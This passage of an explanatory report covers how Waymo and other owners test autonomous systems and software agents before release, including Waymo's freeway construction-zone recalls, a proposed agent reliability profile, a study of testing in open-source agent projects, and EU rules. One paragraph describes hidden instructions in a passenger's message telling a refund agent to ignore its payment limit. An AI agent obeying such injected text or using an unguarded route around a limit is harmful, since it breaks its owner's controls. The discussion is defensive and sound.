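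The board weighs the twelve results by judgement, not by a formula, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. A single event can still block a release, and has done so. Judgement lets the board respond to problems that no formula anticipated, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure room to rationalize a release. A few pass-or-fail floors, like those Hsu and colleagues propose for banks, would leave less room for that.

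When the board approves a release, it also decides how the release will happen. It can leave a difficult condition such as dense fog out of the domain, introduce the software gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage, and allow fewer miles in cities where it is less certain. Limiting mileage limits expected harm, which is the crash rate multiplied by the distance. If the board expects two injury crashes per million miles and allows half a million miles, it expects one injury crash.

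According to *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo repeats this analysis before it changes safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The domain is formally documented. Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator included a statement and map of the domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved on 21 November 2025.

#### A new city

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* explains that in a new city, the company compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline and looks for local peculiarities. Engineers then refine the software where necessary. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a related step, in which the company documents how a new domain differs from earlier ones and which test scenarios it has added as a result. Waymo's cars usually drive with a trained specialist on board first, then carry employees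 without one, and finally carry the public.

The comparison with a baseline should work well for things that happen often. A car will make thousands of left turns in its first weeks in a city, so a change in how well it makes them will soon show. But it may meet very few roads that workers have closed for the night, so a change in how well it handles those could go unnoticed.

### What happened on the freeways

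Waymo's cars had driven on California's freeways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five on the same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports seven more cases in San Francisco in May.

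Waymo restricted its freeway driving and began to update the software on 16 June so that cars would detect and avoid construction zones. According to the recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone.

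Freeway rides resumed later in the year. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

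The DMV stressed in a statement to KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incursions had recurred after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

#### A good crash record and a recurring fault

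Waymo calculates that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones. The cars could have this record and still have the freeway fault, because the crash rate is an average over all driving, and closed freeways make up little of it. Waymo also says the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so it would not count as an injury crash. A company that required only fewer injury crashes than human drivers could therefore release a car that repeatedly drives in among construction workers.

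Regulators face a similar problem. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the European Union's rules for driverless cars and a United Nations regulation both use human driving as the baseline. According to the paper, it is unclear how developers should handle aspects of safety that accident statistics leave out.

The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's whole process works for ordinary driving, but weaker evidence about testing before release, because the company has kept monitoring and correcting its cars in service. The freeway events show that years of earlier driving did not prevent a serious fault. Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars encountered during those years, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests missed the fault or the company underestimated it.

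Other owners can learn more from the fault's return in November. By June, Waymo knew which feature was causing trouble and had at least 13 examples, but its correction still wasn't enough. The examples may also have been too similar. All the cars run much the same software, so if one car fails at a closure, the next can easily fail there too, as three cars did near Burlingame. An owner that corrects a fault should count the different places where it occurred, and test the correction in places that its engineers didn't use to develop it.

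An update can also introduce a new fault. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, which suggests that the August update introduced the fault. Waymo found the incident by monitoring its cars in service. An owner should therefore treat every safety-relevant update as a new release.

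### A limited claim for a software agent

Software agents have no equivalent of Waymo's published criteria, but Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document for banks, the Agent Reliability Profile. It states that one particular agent works reliably within a boundary with four parts. For the airline's refund agent, these might be:

| Part of the boundary | What the airline would write |
|---|---|
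| Autonomy | The agent completes refunds alone and asks a clerk when it is unsure |
| Domain | Requests in English or Spanish about bookings with this airline only |
| Actions | It may read bookings and pay refunds of up to $500, but may not cancel bookings or change fares |
| Controls | The payment software enforces the limit and logs every action |

Each part leads to tests that the agent can fail. The claim about actions is false if the agent's login would allow it to cancel a booking, even if it has never tried. The claim about the domain is false if the agent keeps going when it finds a booking with another airline.

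The stated level of autonomy needs evidence too. Suppose the airline reports that a clerk approves every refund, but its logs show that clerks approve each one within two seconds and never reject any. Hsu and colleagues would classify this agent as working without real approval. They suggest occasionally inserting incorrect proposals to see whether the clerks notice, and having the software block those proposals before they can do harm.

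The profile also lists what the claim excludes. In the paper's two examples, this list is longer than the claim. The claim expires after a month, or earlier if the owner makes a material change to the model, the tools or the controls.

A profile can have one of three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the owner compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the owner tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs those tests. Each of the boundary's four parts has its own level, and the profile as a whole gets the lowest one. If an outside assessor has checked the refund agent's permissions but the airline has only described its domain, the profile stays at Level 1. This prevents an owner from using one well-tested part to make the rest look better.

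The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has shown that a good profile predicts fewer incidents. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that firms have an incentive to classify their own agents favourably. Even so, an owner could write a Level 1 profile in a few days and would probably learn something from the parts it couldn't fill in.

### What developers test in practice

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of testing in 157 open-source agent projects. At least 100 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred, or bookmarked, each project.

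| What the project contains | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of safety or security | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or deliberate attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with hidden instructions or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Ordinary tests check whether the code works, for example whether it saves a setting correctly, but not which action the model will choose. About half of the projects had no visible tests of the model's choices over a whole task.

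The biggest testing gap is for hidden instructions in material an agent reads, such as a passenger's message that tells the refund agent to ignore its payment limit. Of the projects that Dai and colleagues considered exposed to such instructions, 97.8% had no test for them.

Safeguards were more common than tests of them. In 148 projects, a model could trigger commands on the host computer. Of these, 92.6% had some form of approval or authorisation, and 69.6% had a way to isolate the commands. But many projects offered several routes to the same action, and a safeguard on one route may not cover another. For example, an airline might block large refunds on its website but forget that the agent can make the same payment through an internal tool.

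The study covers only public code, and firms may do more testing in private. The presence of a test also doesn't show that the test works. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion and didn't measure how often they had agreed. Even with these limits, an airline that builds its refund agent on such a project shouldn't assume that anyone has tested the project against attacks.

Dai and colleagues recommend tests that fail when a developer removes a safeguard. The airline can check whether it has such a test for the payment limit by switching off the limit in a copy of its system and running its tests. If they all still pass, none of them checks the limit.

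### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the systems it classes as high-risk to test them before release against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. This class includes an agent that judges whether a person can repay a loan, but probably not an ordinary refund agent. The duties were originally to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so an owner should check which date now applies to its system.

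The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, including foreseeable hazards from behaviour that changes as the machine learns. If a self-learning system performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it. The regulation covers industrial robots but excludes many household appliances, so the maker of a cleaning robot would first have to find out which rules cover its product.

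The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. It doesn't require any particular test. An injured person has to show that a defect caused them damage, but not that the firm was negligent. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, so test records may be used in court.

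Courts also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so a warning against using the robot in the dark may give its maker little protection if customers are likely to run it at night. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so a passenger who received too small a refund would need a different legal basis for a claim.

### Should the first customers be part of the test?

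In a staged release, the owner starts with a few customers and adds more as results come in. If the cleaning robot causes serious damage in 1% of runs, releasing it to 60 homes would lead to an incident every day or two, while releasing it to all 5,000 would lead to about 50 a day. With only 60 homes, the firm could stop after the first incident. But if customers take a week to report damage, about four more incidents will happen before the firm learns of the first.

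Real homes also contain things that nobody put on the list, such as fringed rugs and mirrored wardrobes. If the firm tests the robot in 60 randomly chosen homes for a month and it causes no damage, the firm will have good evidence that the robot meets the damage criterion. Its ten test rooms could not provide that evidence. However, the firm can choose randomly only among customers who agree to take part, and people who volunteer for a new robot may have tidier or more modern homes than later buyers.

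The main objection to a staged release is that early customers bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. A first group of 60 homes can also miss a rare problem, just as a small sample of test homes can. And because the trial is cheap, the firm may be tempted to skip tests it could run itself. Engineers should use simple tests, such as switching off a lamp, to find faults before any customer receives the agent.

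#### Consent

A customer can accept a risk only if the firm explains it. For example, the firm should tell the first 60 households that it hasn't tested the robot in dim light, and let them leave the trial at any time. But visitors and neighbours haven't agreed to any risk, and the construction workers on Highway 101 hadn't either. When an agent can hurt people who never agreed to its use, the customer's consent isn't enough, and a regulator has to decide for those people.

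The AI Act sets similar conditions for real-world trials of certain high-risk systems before their release. Participants generally have to give informed consent and may withdraw, the trial may normally last at most six months, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

#### Reversibility

The airline can correct a wrongly refused refund the next day, but it may never recover money it sent to the wrong account. Hsu and colleagues grade an agent's actions by how hard they are to undo, from reading a file to moving money. An owner can use such a scale to stage a release by action instead of by number of customers. The refund agent could begin by drafting decisions for a clerk, then pay small refunds after a day's delay, and larger ones only once the earlier stages have gone well.

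#### Rules for stopping and restarting

The owner should decide before the release what will stop it, who can give the order, and how quickly the order will take effect. A single case of serious damage might be enough to stop it. A rule based on average success needs a method that allows for repeated checks, as N-SCORE does.

Software lets an owner act quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road it could not cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, the company made operational changes the same day.

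A rule for restarting matters as much. Waymo restricted its freeway driving in May, but the fault came back after it resumed. The DMV now requires the company to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return. An owner should set such a condition for itself at the start, before it is losing money from a pause.

The case for a staged release is strongest when failures are mild, easy to notice and reversible, and when the owner has already run every test it can run without customers. A robot sometimes stopping on a rug is that kind of failure. The case is weak for an agent whose worst failure is rare and catastrophic, because a small first group of customers probably won't encounter it, and if they do, the harm can't be undone.
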